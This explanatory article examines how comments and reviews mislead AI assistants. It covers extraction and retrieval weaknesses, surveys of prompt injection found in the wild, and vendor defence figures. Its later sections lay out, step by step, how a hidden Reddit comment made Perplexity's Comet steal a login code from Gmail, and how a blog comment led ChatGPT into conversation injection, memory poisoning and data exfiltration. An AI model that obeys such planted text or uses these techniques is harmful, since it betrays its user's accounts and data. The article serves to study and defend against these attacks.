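# User comments as adversarial input: how forum posts and reviews can distort what an AI assistant concludes about a website

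## How a visitor's comment reaches an AI assistant

Many websites carry user-generated content, text written by visitors rather than the site's owner, such as article comments, reviews, forum posts and wiki edits. Here, an AI assistant is any system built on a language model that reads web pages for a user, whether it only answers questions or also acts on the user's behalf. An assistant reads user-generated content along with the rest of the page and usually keeps no record of who wrote which sentence. A visitor's comment can therefore change what the assistant concludes about the page, a business mentioned on it, or the host site (the website where the comment appears).

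The best-known case involved no attacker. In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, short generated answers in its search results, to users across the United States. When someone searched for a way to make cheese stick to pizza, the Overview suggested adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce. A screenshot spread online, and 404 Media traced the advice to an 11-year-old Reddit post. Digital Trends and most other people who looked at the post took it for an obvious joke.

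Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post about the errors, says they usually happen because the model misreads the query or the tone of a page, or finds few good pages to work from. The model rarely makes things up, according to the post, because Overviews show only information that top web results support. The post attributes the glue error to "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums". Another user asked how many rocks to eat, a question that almost no serious page discusses, and the Overview relied on satire that a geological software company had republished. A single comment presumably carries the most weight on questions like this, where few other pages compete with it.

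Google responded by limiting the use of user-generated content in answers that could mislead. But the joke had already spread beyond Reddit, and 9to5Google found Overviews that repeated the advice, drawing on news articles about the glue answer. Fortune (2024) called this a feedback loop, although its reporters got no Overview when they searched for pizza, cheese and glue.

### From the page to the model

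A comment can lose its context on the way to a model. In a hypothetical example, a local news site publishes a short article about a bicycle repair shop. Three visitors comment on the article, and the second comment is false.

| Part of the page | What a human sees around it | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Article | Site logo, large headline, the editor's name | Otterbank Cycles has reopened. A basic service costs £45 and takes two days. |
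| First comment | Small type under the heading "Comments", a username, 12 likes | They fixed my old tourer last week. Friendly people. |
| Second comment | Small type, a username with a "new member" badge, no likes | The price is £90 now and they keep your bike for a month. |
| Third comment | Small type, a username, 2 likes | Is there parking nearby? |

The assistant first has to fetch the page. An AI browser, a web browser with a built-in language model, takes whatever page its user has open. According to *Voluntary Servitude* (Zendel, Levy and colleagues, 2026), such a browser passes the whole page to the model without filtering the comments. Other assistants go through a search engine. Some then download the full page, while others read only the search snippet, the line or two of page text returned with each result.

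A downloaded page arrives as HTML, the code a browser uses to draw the visible layout. Most of that code is useless to a language model, so many systems run an extractor, a program that keeps the readable text and discards the rest. According to its manual, *With Python*, the open-source extractor Trafilatura includes comment sections by default. Its default output is plain text without metadata.

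Trafilatura's source code shows that the program first removes the comments from the page and stores them separately, then extracts the article. When it writes plain text, it puts the comments back after the article with only a single line break between them, so the output no longer shows that they have different authors. A developer can switch metadata on, but this only adds a header at the top with the article's title and author, so the comments also appear under the article author's name.

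If the usernames and badges drop out along with the layout, which depends on how the site built its page, the model receives this:

> Otterbank Cycles has reopened. A basic service costs £45 and takes two days.  
> They fixed my old tourer last week. Friendly people.  
> The price is £90 now and they keep your bike for a month.  
> Is there parking nearby?

Nothing here shows that the third line came from a new account that nobody has endorsed. The word "now" even makes it look like a correction to the first price.

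Some extractors drop comments. Readability, the extractor behind the Firefox browser's Reader View, has a list of words that count against a block of a page. The copy in Chromium, Google's open-source browser project, includes "comment", "replies" and "disqus" (a commenting service). But the program matches these words against the names that web designers gave the blocks, which are a poor guide to who wrote the text inside. A bug report to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, describes how Reader View removed parts of the code samples in a programming article because the designer had used the word "comment" in the label for a programmer's notes. The program can just as easily keep visitors' text if the block has a name that isn't on the list. In a forum thread, the visitors' posts are the main text, and on a wiki, a visitor's sentence sits inside the article, where a human cannot pick it out by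 the layout either.

The next step is retrieval, in which the system selects pages or passages to give the model. Many systems split long documents into passages and choose among those. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes the usual method, in which the retriever turns the query and each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly captures meaning, and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. This method tests for relevance without checking whether a passage is true or comes from the site's owner. For the query "what does a service at Otterbank Cycles cost now", the false comment may well match better than the article does. Splitting can make the problem worse by putting the heading "Comments" in one passage and the comment itself in the next.

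A comment can also fail to reach the model at any of these steps. The extractor may skip it, or the search engine may rank another page higher. Researchers therefore measure exposure, the share of runs in which the altered page reaches the model. Exposure can be substantial, since 17–23% of the addresses retrieved by the research assistants that Zhang and colleagues measured led to user-generated content.

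Last, the system assembles the context, the complete text the model uses to produce its answer. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) lists the usual contents: the user's request, the conversation so far, the system's tool calls, and their results. The developer's instructions are also included, often through a template with a slot for the retrieved page. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) describes the result as one flat stream of tokens (words or pieces of words), in which the model has to infer which parts carry authority. The sentence about the £90 service is now a few lines from the user's question, in the same form.

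### Why the model has no firm boundary

Older systems had a similar problem and largely solved it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, draws a comparison with databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into an ordinary field on a web page, and a badly built site executes it. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the visitor's input to the database so that it can never be interpreted as a command. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) describes an earlier case, a telephone network that carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so that a whistle could operate the switch. Telephone companies fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel.

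A language model does not receive instructions and data through separate channels. It predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and David C argues that this process does not distinguish data from instructions. He concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed in the way SQL injection was for databases.

Developers label the parts of the context. Markers show where the user's message begins and where the output of a tool, such as a downloaded web page, begins, and training teaches the model to give the user's message more authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether a model's internal activity reflects these labels. The researchers wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in different labels and trained simple classifiers to recognise each passage's label from the model's internal activity. Because the text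 was identical each time, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. Yet when the researchers put text written in the style of a user's request under the tool-output label, the classifiers mostly identified it as user text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice, but not as a hard security boundary. Labels are weaker still against user comments, because one label covers the whole page. It marks the text as coming from the web but doesn't show which lines the site's editor wrote and which a visitor wrote, so even a model that respected the label perfectly could not use it to tell them apart.

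When the term "prompt injection" appeared in 2022, people at first pictured a user typing the injected text into a chatbot. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first account of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places an instruction in material the assistant will read, so that it obeys the attacker instead of its user. Their main point was that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions. They listed social media posts among the places where an attacker could leave such text for a search to find. They also showed that the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser took in instructions from the page a user had open, even ones the user could not see.

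### What the comment can do to the answer

User-generated content may contain a planted instruction, which tells the assistant to do something. The assistant may obey it, or may read it and carry on with the user's task. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) stresses that an instruction can be present in the input without the attack succeeding, so a test that detects the instruction does not show that the attack worked.

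A comment can do harm without containing any instructions. A planted claim states something false that the assistant may then treat as true in its answers. The second comment on the Otterbank page is an example. The glue joke worked the same way, though its author presumably did not mean to mislead a search engine that would not exist in this form for another decade. Willison (2024), in *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search*, calls gullibility a fundamental trait of all language models. Zendel and colleagues exploited that trait with invented reviews that steer a recommendation without instructing the model.

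The assistant may also grow suspicious of the source. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) gave models a set of documents about earbuds, one of which contained a hidden instruction to promote a particular brand. Two of the three Claude models tested recommended that brand less often than they had without the instruction, so the instruction affected their answers even though they didn't follow it. A plain accusation in a comment can also make the assistant suspicious, but then the suspicion comes from believing a planted claim.

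These effects call for different defences. An injection detector, a classifier that screens text for planted instructions before the model reads it, can look for orders in a comment, but a false price contains no instruction to detect. When a planted instruction could make the assistant suspicious of the website, detecting it is not enough, because the assistant must also avoid blaming someone who did not write it.

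The harm also depends on whether the assistant misjudges the page, the business or the whole site. Suppose it reads the Otterbank page and reports that the article puts the price of a service at £90. It has misjudged the page, and the editor appears to have published an error. If it tells the user that Otterbank Cycles is slow and expensive and suggests a competitor, this harms a business that may not know the page exists. It might also conclude that the news site is unreliable and treat the site's other articles with the same distrust. The owner would find this last mistake the hardest to trace back to one comment. Judgements can spread beyond the text that prompted them. In Paeng's experiment, the brand suffered even though its other three documents were untouched. However, a penalty that spreads across a brand may not spread across a website.

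### What the attacker needs

An attacker needs only an ordinary account. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker uses features open to everyone on a public platform, such as posting a comment on Reddit or editing a Wikipedia article. The attacker has no control over the search engine, the retrieval system or the model, and doesn't need to know how the user will phrase the question. Searching for the topic first helps the attacker see which pages keep coming up. Zendel and colleagues assume even less preparation. Their attacker posts reviews and knows what kind of service the target competes in. Neither attack involves breaking into the host site, whose software publishes the comment as its owner intended.

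Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* that a platform's permission to publish does not imply any authority to direct a reader's assistant. The assistant's design can give commenters that authority by accident. According to Zendel and colleagues, an application is open to attack through comments when it reads platforms where anyone can post, places what it finds there in the model's context as evidence, and turns the model's choice into a recommendation or an action. Shopping assistants, AI browsers and answer engines can all meet these conditions in normal use.

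## From spam links to instructions written for machines

Long before language models read user comments, people were writing them to influence search engines. In the early 2000s, Google ranked pages partly by PageRank, a score that counts a link to a page as a recommendation and gives more weight to links from high-scoring pages. Many blogs let strangers post links in the comments, and those links could count as recommendations even if the blogger didn't know the site. A seller of discount pills who posted the same link on a thousand blogs could gain a little from each one, even if nobody clicked it.

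Google's *Hard facts about comment spam* (2009) describes crude spam that filled comment fields with gibberish and links. It also describes a less obvious kind, a bland compliment posted under a username that advertised a product and linked to the seller's site. Some spammers used scripts to post, according to Google's *Simplified Chinese blog* (2007).

### Taking the value out of a link

Google's *Preventing comment spam* (2005) announced an attribute, rel="nofollow", that blog software would add to every link a visitor posted. The link looked and worked the same for a human, but Google gave it no credit when ranking the page it led to. MSN Search and Yahoo supported the scheme, as did the makers of WordPress, LiveJournal, Blogger and other blog software. Most bloggers got the change automatically through a software update.

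The nofollow attribute applied only to the links in a comment. Google even advised bloggers not to add it to their own links to comments pages, because interesting discussion could happen there.

The remedy removed the reward for spam, but spammers kept posting. Before the announcement, Willison (2005), in *rel="nofollow"*, reported the blogger Mark Pilgrim's prediction that spammers would continue in the hope of hitting an undefended site. Willison was more optimistic, but Pilgrim turned out to be closer to the truth, at least for one blogging program. In *Preventing Comment Spam*, a thread on the support forum for the blog software Serendipity, Rob asked for the attribute. A core developer replied that the program had used it for nearly a year, and that it had made the spam worthless but had not stopped the spammers. A script can post another comment with almost no effort, so its owner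 has little reason to check which sites still reward spam.

Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Nofollow Link Attribute Didn't Help Improve Blog Comments; Sorry* (2019) reports that nofollow had not made the comments on Google's own blog useful, and that Google had turned them off.

Later that year Google (2019) added two more values for the attribute: rel="sponsored" for paid links and rel="ugc" for links in user-generated content. It also stopped promising to ignore marked links and now treats all three values as hints, because links contain information it wants to use, such as the words people choose to describe a page. It said that a marked link would still earn no ranking credit in most cases. Willison (2019) found the announcement confusing and very unclear about what the hints would do.

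A site can add rel="ugc" to a link's HTML to record that the link came from a visitor. Assistants need much the same information about text, but the attribute covers only links, so it can't mark a false statement about a repair shop's prices. An extractor that outputs plain text would discard the attribute anyway.

### What comment spam does to the host site

Spam can also make the host site lose its place in search results. In 2005 Google stressed that the nofollow attribute did not count against the site where a comment appeared, but its later guidance treats the spam itself as a problem for the site. Google (2008) mentions forums so full of spam that they no longer appear in its search, and tells their owners to clean them up and then request reconsideration.

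Google's *Prevent portions of your site from being abused by spam* (2021) states more explicitly that low-quality content on some parts of a website can affect the ranking of the whole site, which means comments can lower Google's view of the site that hosts them. Google may also remove or demote pages overrun with other people's spam, or take a manual action, which is a penalty applied by its staff.

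How much spam this takes is less clear. The guidance refers to hundreds of spam pages or thousands of posts, and nothing in it suggests that one bad comment would hurt a healthy site. Enforcement is also hard to judge from outside. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Increase Enforcement On User Generated Content Spam With Penalties?* (2021) reports that a Google representative gave no real reply when asked whether penalties would increase. It also notes that Google had been issuing fewer manual actions over the years, even as spam grew.

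It can be reasonable to judge a whole site by the spam its users post. A forum with thousands of spam posts is a poor search result, whoever wrote them, and its owner has evidently neglected it. A single planted instruction doesn't show that a site is poor or neglected, because someone could have posted it a minute before the assistant read the page.

Google's *Prevent user-generated spam on your site and platform* suggests that site owners use a noindex tag to keep new users' posts out of the search index until those users have built up some reputation. The 2021 post recommends putting all user-generated content in one directory, so the owner can find and clean it more easily. Google lists manual actions in Search Console, its dashboard for site owners. If an assistant tells one user that a site looks unreliable, the owner gets no comparable notice and would probably never learn of it.

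### Why a sentence is harder to discount

PageRank is roughly a sum over the links that point to a page. A search engine can leave a suspicious link out of that sum and run the rest of the calculation as before. Because reading a link is a separate step from counting it, the search engine can still read the excluded link, follow it and check it for signs of spam.

A language model has no separate weight for comments that a developer could set to zero. Once a comment is in the context, it can affect every word of the answer that follows. Labels and warnings don't reliably prevent this, so the only sure way to stop a sentence from influencing the model is to remove it before it enters the context.

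Removing comments discards useful information, which nofollow never did. Nofollow stripped the credit from visitors' links, but the links still worked for readers. Removing the comments from the Otterbank page would get rid of the false £90 price, but also of the comment from a customer who found the staff friendly, and on a forum it would remove almost the whole page.

Part of the old remedy carries over to AI assistants. An assistant that depends on a search engine is unlikely to find a page that the search engine hasn't indexed, so keeping new users' posts out of the index should protect it too. This doesn't protect an AI browser, which reads whatever page its user has open.

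Comment spammers benefited from higher rankings in a few search engines, and the three that backed nofollow could remove most of that benefit by changing how they calculated rankings. But many developers build AI assistants, in different ways, and they have no shared score to adjust. Link spammers also needed many links, while one sentence on the right page may be enough to change an assistant's answer.

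Gavish (2026), a member of Google's security staff, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem you "solve" and move on from.

### How common injections are on the live web

Researchers have begun to search the web for injections that people have published. Their counts include instructions from site owners as well as visitors, so they are better evidence of how common injection is in general than of how common it is in comments.

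The largest study with published counts is *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026). It covers about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate websites). A search of these pages for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection found 27,860 matches. Many were harmless, since tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. A partly automated, partly manual review left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages.

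That works out at about one page in 124,000. By host it is 285 out of 24.8 million, or about one in 87,000.

The paper's headline figure of roughly 11,700 pages is unsuitable for this calculation because it includes results from Censys and Shodan, two search services for internet-connected servers. The researchers searched those services only for pages that matched their phrases, so there is no count of non-matching pages to include in the denominator.

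Such a low base rate makes automatic screening difficult. On this crawl, an injection detector that wrongly flagged one harmless page in a thousand would raise about 124 false alarms for every page that contained an injection.

The true rate is probably higher, because the search could only find phrases on its list. Khodayari and colleagues call their result a lower bound and note that they may have missed instructions that were disguised or not in English. Planted claims would not appear in the count at all. The study reports that 99% of the injections it found try to replace the model's task outright, but the search favored that kind because many of its phrases were orders to do so.

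About 70% of the injections in the full collection were in parts of a page that a browser never displays. Just over half were in HTTP headers, lines of technical information that a server sends with a page. Visitors normally can't control these.

Another 356 were in HTML comments, which are notes in a page's code, usually written by programmers, that the browser does not show. They are unrelated to the comments readers leave under an article. Hackread's *Hackers Use Hidden Website Instructions in New Attacks on AI Assistants* also lists HTML comments as a hiding place, alongside tiny fonts and transparent text.

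Visitors have some ways to hide content in their posts. For example, forum spammers have coloured their links black to look like ordinary text, according to Search Engine Journal.

#### What the injections try to do

Most of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found have little to do with a site's reputation. The largest group, 8,894 of the 15,387 in the full collection, is meant to disrupt the machine reading the page, typically by making it produce nonsense. A group of 4,093 is meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 are traps meant to expose automated visitors. An injection can belong to more than one group.

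Only 1,521, about a tenth, try to manipulate reputation. The study's subcategories for these are all forms of promotion, such as pushing a product, demanding a citation or forcing a positive review. None covers instructions meant mainly to make a site or business look bad. Such attacks may be rare, or people who attempt them may use wording the search did not cover.

The researchers also tested whether the injections worked. They asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing 100 of the injections, giving each model the page in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with either the HTML code or a structured snapshot of the displayed page, and 0.2% with the server's raw response. The smallest models followed it most often, in 8% of runs with plain text.

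This may be a weaker argument than it seems against extractors that strip a page down to its words. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that the code helps because it reveals that an instruction was hidden, which looks suspicious. A comment displayed openly under an article gives no such clue, so the benefit may be smaller for user-generated content. Some of the difference also comes from failed runs, in which the model could not follow the instruction because it gave no answer. About a fifth of the runs with HTML and a quarter of those with the raw response ended in errors because the input was too long for some models.

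#### Google's scan and Forcepoint's cases

In April 2026 Google published its own scan, also based on Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots each contain two to three billion pages. The archive includes blogs, forums and their comments, but leaves out most social media. Google searched for known phrases, had its Gemini model judge whether each suspicious passage fitted the document around it, and then checked the results by hand.

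Google found pranks, attempts to shape summaries, search promotion and efforts to keep AI systems away. It also found malicious attempts to steal data or delete a user's files. Detections of these malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

The 32% increase is hard to interpret because Google gives no absolute numbers, so it could mean eight more cases or eight thousand. Google describes the attempts as unsophisticated and thinks most were experiments or pranks, although it expects their scale and sophistication to grow.

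That same month the security company Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten cases from live websites. The attackers' aims included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing API keys (passwords that programs use). Sewani explains that his team was hunting for threats. Nobody counted the harmless pages, so the cases don't show how common such attacks are.

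In *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Sewani also told Infosecurity Magazine that a browser AI is low-risk if it can only summarise. That is reasonable if the worry is stolen money or deleted files, but a distorted summary itself harms a business whose customers rely on that summary.

### How many came from visitors

Of these three sources, only Khodayari and colleagues count injections by who posted them. They sorted the Common Crawl injections by hand into three groups.

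| Who supplied the text | Injections | Share of injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 80.6% | 7,491 | 179 |
| Contributors, such as companies advertising jobs | 2,124 | 17.6% | 2,058 | 25 |
| Visitors, for example in comments and forum posts | 220 | 1.8% | 127 | 81 |

Visitors therefore wrote very few of the known injections. Theirs appeared on 127 of 1.2 billion pages, or about one page in 9.4 million. If job advertisements and marketplace listings count as user-generated content, its share of the injections rises to 19%. But those texts have paying or registered authors and are usually the main content of their pages.

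Visitors are much more prominent when injections are counted by host. Their injections appeared on 81 of the 285 affected hosts, or 28%. Operators' totals are inflated because an operator can add the same line to every page with one server setting, while visitors usually post one comment at a time. The host count is probably the better guide for site owners who want to know whether this happens to sites like theirs.

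Neither figure measures the risk for a page that has comments. The 1.2 billion pages include many where visitors cannot post anything, so the rate among pages with comments must be higher, but the study doesn't include a count of those pages. Common Crawl also misses most content behind a login, and probably many comments that load only after the page has opened.

Some of the 220 may not have been attacks. The study found that people use injections in forums to expose automated accounts, but it does not list the visitors' aims separately.

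Google reports that it mostly found individual website authors, which suggests that visitors were a minority there too, but it does not break down its cases by author or say how many came from forums or comment sections. Forcepoint's ten cases are too few and too selectively chosen to estimate the visitors' share.

### Companies that address their visitors' assistants

Site owners have a simpler method that needs no hidden text on the page. Microsoft found companies using the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their own websites to influence visitors' assistants. Clicking a button opens the assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains the summary request the visitor expects and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. An assistant that keeps memories between conversations may save this as a user preference and favour the company weeks later.

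Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning. Over 60 days, its researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and identified 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All 31 companies were real businesses, including a security vendor. Companies could make the buttons with free software, which its makers advertised as a way to get a website into an assistant's memory.

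The count includes attempts whether or not they worked. Microsoft says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Links found in email also don't indicate how many websites use such buttons.

An instruction planted in a comment reaches the model as part of a web page, and a well-trained model should give it little authority. But the text behind the button arrives as the user's own message, because the user clicked the button. The company gains directly from promoting itself, and it controls the page, so no moderator will remove the button.

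The two methods could still combine. Microsoft points out that many websites with these buttons also have comment sections or forums. An assistant that has stored such a site as authoritative may trust everything on it, which would give an instruction planted in a comment more weight. Microsoft describes this as a risk and reports no test of it.

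## Instructions hidden in comments: the Comet and ChatGPT tests

In 2025, two security teams tested what a single comment could do when the AI assistant reading it also had access to its user's private data. Researchers at the browser company Brave attacked Perplexity's AI browser Comet through a Reddit comment, and researchers at the security company Tenable attacked ChatGPT through a blog comment. Both attacks succeeded, even though the user had only asked for a summary of the page. These were demonstrations, and neither team reported that anyone had stolen a real person's data this way.

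### A Reddit comment in a logged-in browser

Brave was developing an assistant, Leo, to carry out tasks on websites, such as booking flights. Brave's researchers looked at existing products for comparison and found a weakness in Comet. Chaikin and Sahib explain in *Agentic Browser Security* that when a user asked for a summary, Comet sent part of the page to its model without separating the user's request from the page's text.

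For the demonstration, they placed a planted instruction in a comment under a Reddit post and hid it with a spoiler tag, a Reddit feature that covers text until a reader clicks on it. Someone scrolling through the thread would see only a covered line. Comet read the text underneath as soon as the user clicked the button for a summary. The assistant then took these steps without any further input from the user:

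1. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and found the email address.
2. It went to Perplexity's login page through a slightly altered address, which got around the existing login, and requested a one-time password for that email address.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the one-time password.
4. It posted the email address and the password as a reply to the original Reddit comment.

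The attacker, and presumably anyone else reading the thread at the time, could then read the reply and take over the Perplexity account. The access to Gmail is more worrying, because many other services also send login codes and password resets by email.

Chaikin and Sahib give no success rate. Their demonstration shows that the attack could work, but not how often it would have worked on ordinary users.

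### Why the same-origin policy gave no protection

Browsers have long used a rule called the same-origin policy to keep websites from reading each other's data. Under this rule, a script (a program that a page runs in the browser) can normally read data only from its own origin. A page's origin consists of its protocol (such as https), its domain name and its port, a number that identifies a service on the server.

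Suppose someone is logged in to Gmail in one tab and opens a malicious page in another. A script on that page can send a request to Gmail, but the browser won't let the script read the response. A website can let other sites read its responses through cross-origin resource sharing, but Gmail has no reason to allow this for a stranger's page.

In Brave's test, the assistant opened Gmail as the user would have, without any script from Reddit trying to read it. Gmail showed the assistant the inbox because the user was logged in. Once the password was in the model's context, the assistant could type it into any other website. The same-origin policy doesn't restrict that step, since people have always been free to read something on one site and type it on another. Chaikin and Sahib conclude that the policy is effectively useless against an assistant that follows malicious instructions with all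 of its user's privileges.

The attacker also needed less skill than before. Previously, a commenter who wanted to attack other readers had to get a script past the host site's filters, and even then the script could read only that site's data. The comment in Brave's test was ordinary text, which Reddit is supposed to publish, and it reached accounts on two other websites. Eriksen, an expert whom Fortune (2025) interviewed about AI browsers, attributed the problem to delegating authority to a system without strong isolation or a clear permission model.

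### Perplexity's fixes and Brave's proposals

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity made a first fix two days later, but Brave retested Comet the next day and found the fix incomplete. A final test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was gone, so Brave published its findings on 20 August. Further testing after publication showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully fixed the flaw, and Brave reported it again.

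This back-and-forth may have happened partly because such a fix is hard to check. A tester can confirm that the old wording no longer works, but can't try every other way to phrase the same instruction.

The first of Chaikin and Sahib's four proposed defences was for the browser to clearly separate the user's instructions from the page's text when it sends both to the model. Willison (2025), in a note also titled *Agentic Browser Security*, replied, "If only it were that easy!" and wrote that nobody had demonstrated a convincing way for a model to tell the two apart in nearly three years of attempts. Brave's post partly allows for this by also advising browsers to treat the model's output as potentially unsafe once the model has read a page.

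The other three proposals don't rely on the model to recognise a planted instruction:

- **A check on each action.** Separate software would compare what the assistant is about to do with what the user asked for. Opening Gmail has nothing to do with summarising a Reddit thread, so a working check should have stopped this attack early.
- **Confirmation by the user.** The browser would ask before any sensitive step, such as sending an email. In Brave's test this might have blocked the public reply, but the assistant would already have read the inbox by then.
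- **Isolation.** The browser would keep its agent mode apart from ordinary browsing, so a request for a summary would not come with access to the user's accounts.

Isolation looks like the best of these for summaries, because an attacker who planted an instruction would have nothing to steal. It helps less with tasks like answering an email, which need a logged-in account.

None of the three protects the summary itself. Suppose the comment had told Comet to describe the Reddit poster as a fraud. The assistant would have produced a summary, as the user asked, without opening another site or doing anything that requires confirmation.

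Willison expected that agentic browser extensions could never be built safely, and he noted that Brave was developing a similar feature itself. In Brave's next post, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib call indirect prompt injection a systemic challenge for all AI browsers. Willison's summary of the post describes new attacks on Comet and another browser, Fellou. After a user took a screenshot of a page, Comet followed instructions written in an image too faintly for a human to see. Fellou opened Gmail and leaked the title of an email when the user had only told it to visit a page. It wasn't clear to Willison whether either company had fixed the flaw.

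### A blog comment that reached ChatGPT's memories

ChatGPT had a form of isolation that Comet lacked. ChatGPT can save facts about a user as memories, which it adds to the context of later conversations. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) concludes from experiments that ChatGPT used a second, less capable model called SearchGPT to open web pages, and that SearchGPT had no access to the memories or the user's conversation. In one experiment, ChatGPT had saved a memory that the user wanted emojis in every answer. SearchGPT answered without emojis, as expected if it had no access to that memory.

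SearchGPT therefore had no private data to leak if it followed a planted instruction. Tenable's researchers looked for a way around this. They set up their own blogs with dummy articles and posted a planted instruction in the comments. When they asked ChatGPT to summarise an article, SearchGPT followed the instruction in the comment.

In the simplest version of the attack, SearchGPT ended its summary with a link to a malicious website, without showing that the link came from a stranger's comment. The user still had to click the link, but Tenable thinks people are more likely to do so because they trust ChatGPT.

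A second version of the attack targeted private data. The comment made SearchGPT end its summary with further instructions, written for ChatGPT. ChatGPT displayed the summary and kept it as part of the conversation. When the user sent another message, ChatGPT reread the conversation and followed the instructions, which appeared to be part of its own earlier answer. Tenable calls this technique conversation injection.

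The attack needed two more flaws to work unnoticed. The user would normally have seen the instructions in the summary, but a bug in the ChatGPT website hid certain text while keeping it in the conversation. OpenAI also used a filter to remove unsafe links from answers, but it let through any address belonging to Microsoft's search engine Bing, including Bing's redirects to other websites. The researchers sent out private information one letter at a time by having ChatGPT load images through these redirects.

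In another Tenable test, SearchGPT caused ChatGPT to save a memory that made it leak data in later conversations too. ChatGPT displayed a notice that it had updated its memory, but a user who saw such notices regularly might well have ignored it.

The researchers even attacked someone who had not asked about any particular page. They created a website on an obscure topic, waited for it to be indexed, and asked ChatGPT a question about that topic. Their site showed the planted instruction only to SearchGPT and sent other visitors a harmless page. Commenters can't normally do this because the host site decides what each visitor receives, so moderators and other readers can see their text too.

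### What OpenAI had fixed

Tenable published its findings on 5 November 2025. By then it had worked with OpenAI to fix some of the seven vulnerabilities and techniques it described, but several still worked. SecurityBrief UK also reported that some flaws remained open. Tenable did most of the research on GPT-4o, but it also demonstrated the malicious link and the hidden conversation injection on the newer GPT-5.

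Tenable's separate advisory on the memory attack, *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, lists it as unpatched. Tenable sent OpenAI the full report on 30 December 2024 and asked for a status update six times between January and March 2025. The advisory's timeline ends there, so the listing is weak evidence of whether the attack was still unpatched in November.

Özarslan, a co-founder of the security company Picus Security, called these classic web application flaws repackaged for AI (Underhill, 2025, *ChatGPT Bugs Put Private Data at Risk*). That fairly describes the display bug and the link filter, which OpenAI could repair like any other software. A better filter would have stopped the data from leaving by that route, even if ChatGPT still followed the comment. The description fits the first step less well, because SearchGPT followed the comment through prompt injection,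 which Tenable doubted anyone would fix systematically in the near future.

### How the two attacks compare

| | Comet | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| What the user did | Asked for a summary of a Reddit post | Asked for a summary of a blog post, then sent another message |
| What the assistant could reach | Websites where the user was logged in | Memories and chat history |
| What the user saw | A covered comment, and no request for approval | A normal-looking summary with the instructions hidden |
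| What the host site contributed | A place for the comment, a way to cover it, and a way to return the data | A place for the comment |
| How the data left | A public reply on Reddit | Image links that went through Bing |
| Status at publication | Fix incomplete | Some flaws fixed, several still open in GPT-5 |

Comet exposed far more than ChatGPT did, and the attack on it was simpler. Once Comet had accepted the comment as an instruction, it had everything it needed to carry out the rest of the attack. To attack ChatGPT, Tenable had to combine several weaknesses and wait for the user to send a second message. ChatGPT's separate browsing model failed to keep the memories safe, but it added steps to the attack, and OpenAI could have stopped the attack by fixing any one of several weaknesses.

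In the Comet test, Reddit published a comment, hid it at the commenter's request and published a reply, all of which it does every day. Reddit's good reputation mattered mostly because it gave the user no reason to avoid the thread, whereas they might have avoided an unknown website.

The ChatGPT test provides less evidence about trusted websites, because the blogs belonged to Tenable. Tenable warns that attackers could post such comments on popular blogs and news sites, but it did not test whether a comment would survive moderation there, or whether SearchGPT would still follow it among several hundred others. The attack relied instead on trust in Bing, whose addresses got the data past OpenAI's filter.

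### How vendors have responded

AI companies now try to make the model harder to fool and also put other safeguards around it. In November 2025, Anthropic published separate results for the two. In its browser tests, an automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment and could adapt to what happened.

| Model | Model alone | With older safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
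| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The percentages are the share of attacks that succeeded. The older safeguards made little difference to Opus 4.5, while the improved ones cut the success rate of attacks on it by more than four-fifths. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, did better with the improved safeguards than Opus 4.5 did without them. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, the improvements were to classifiers and the mechanisms that intervene when an attack appears. The article describes a success rate of about 1% as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem.

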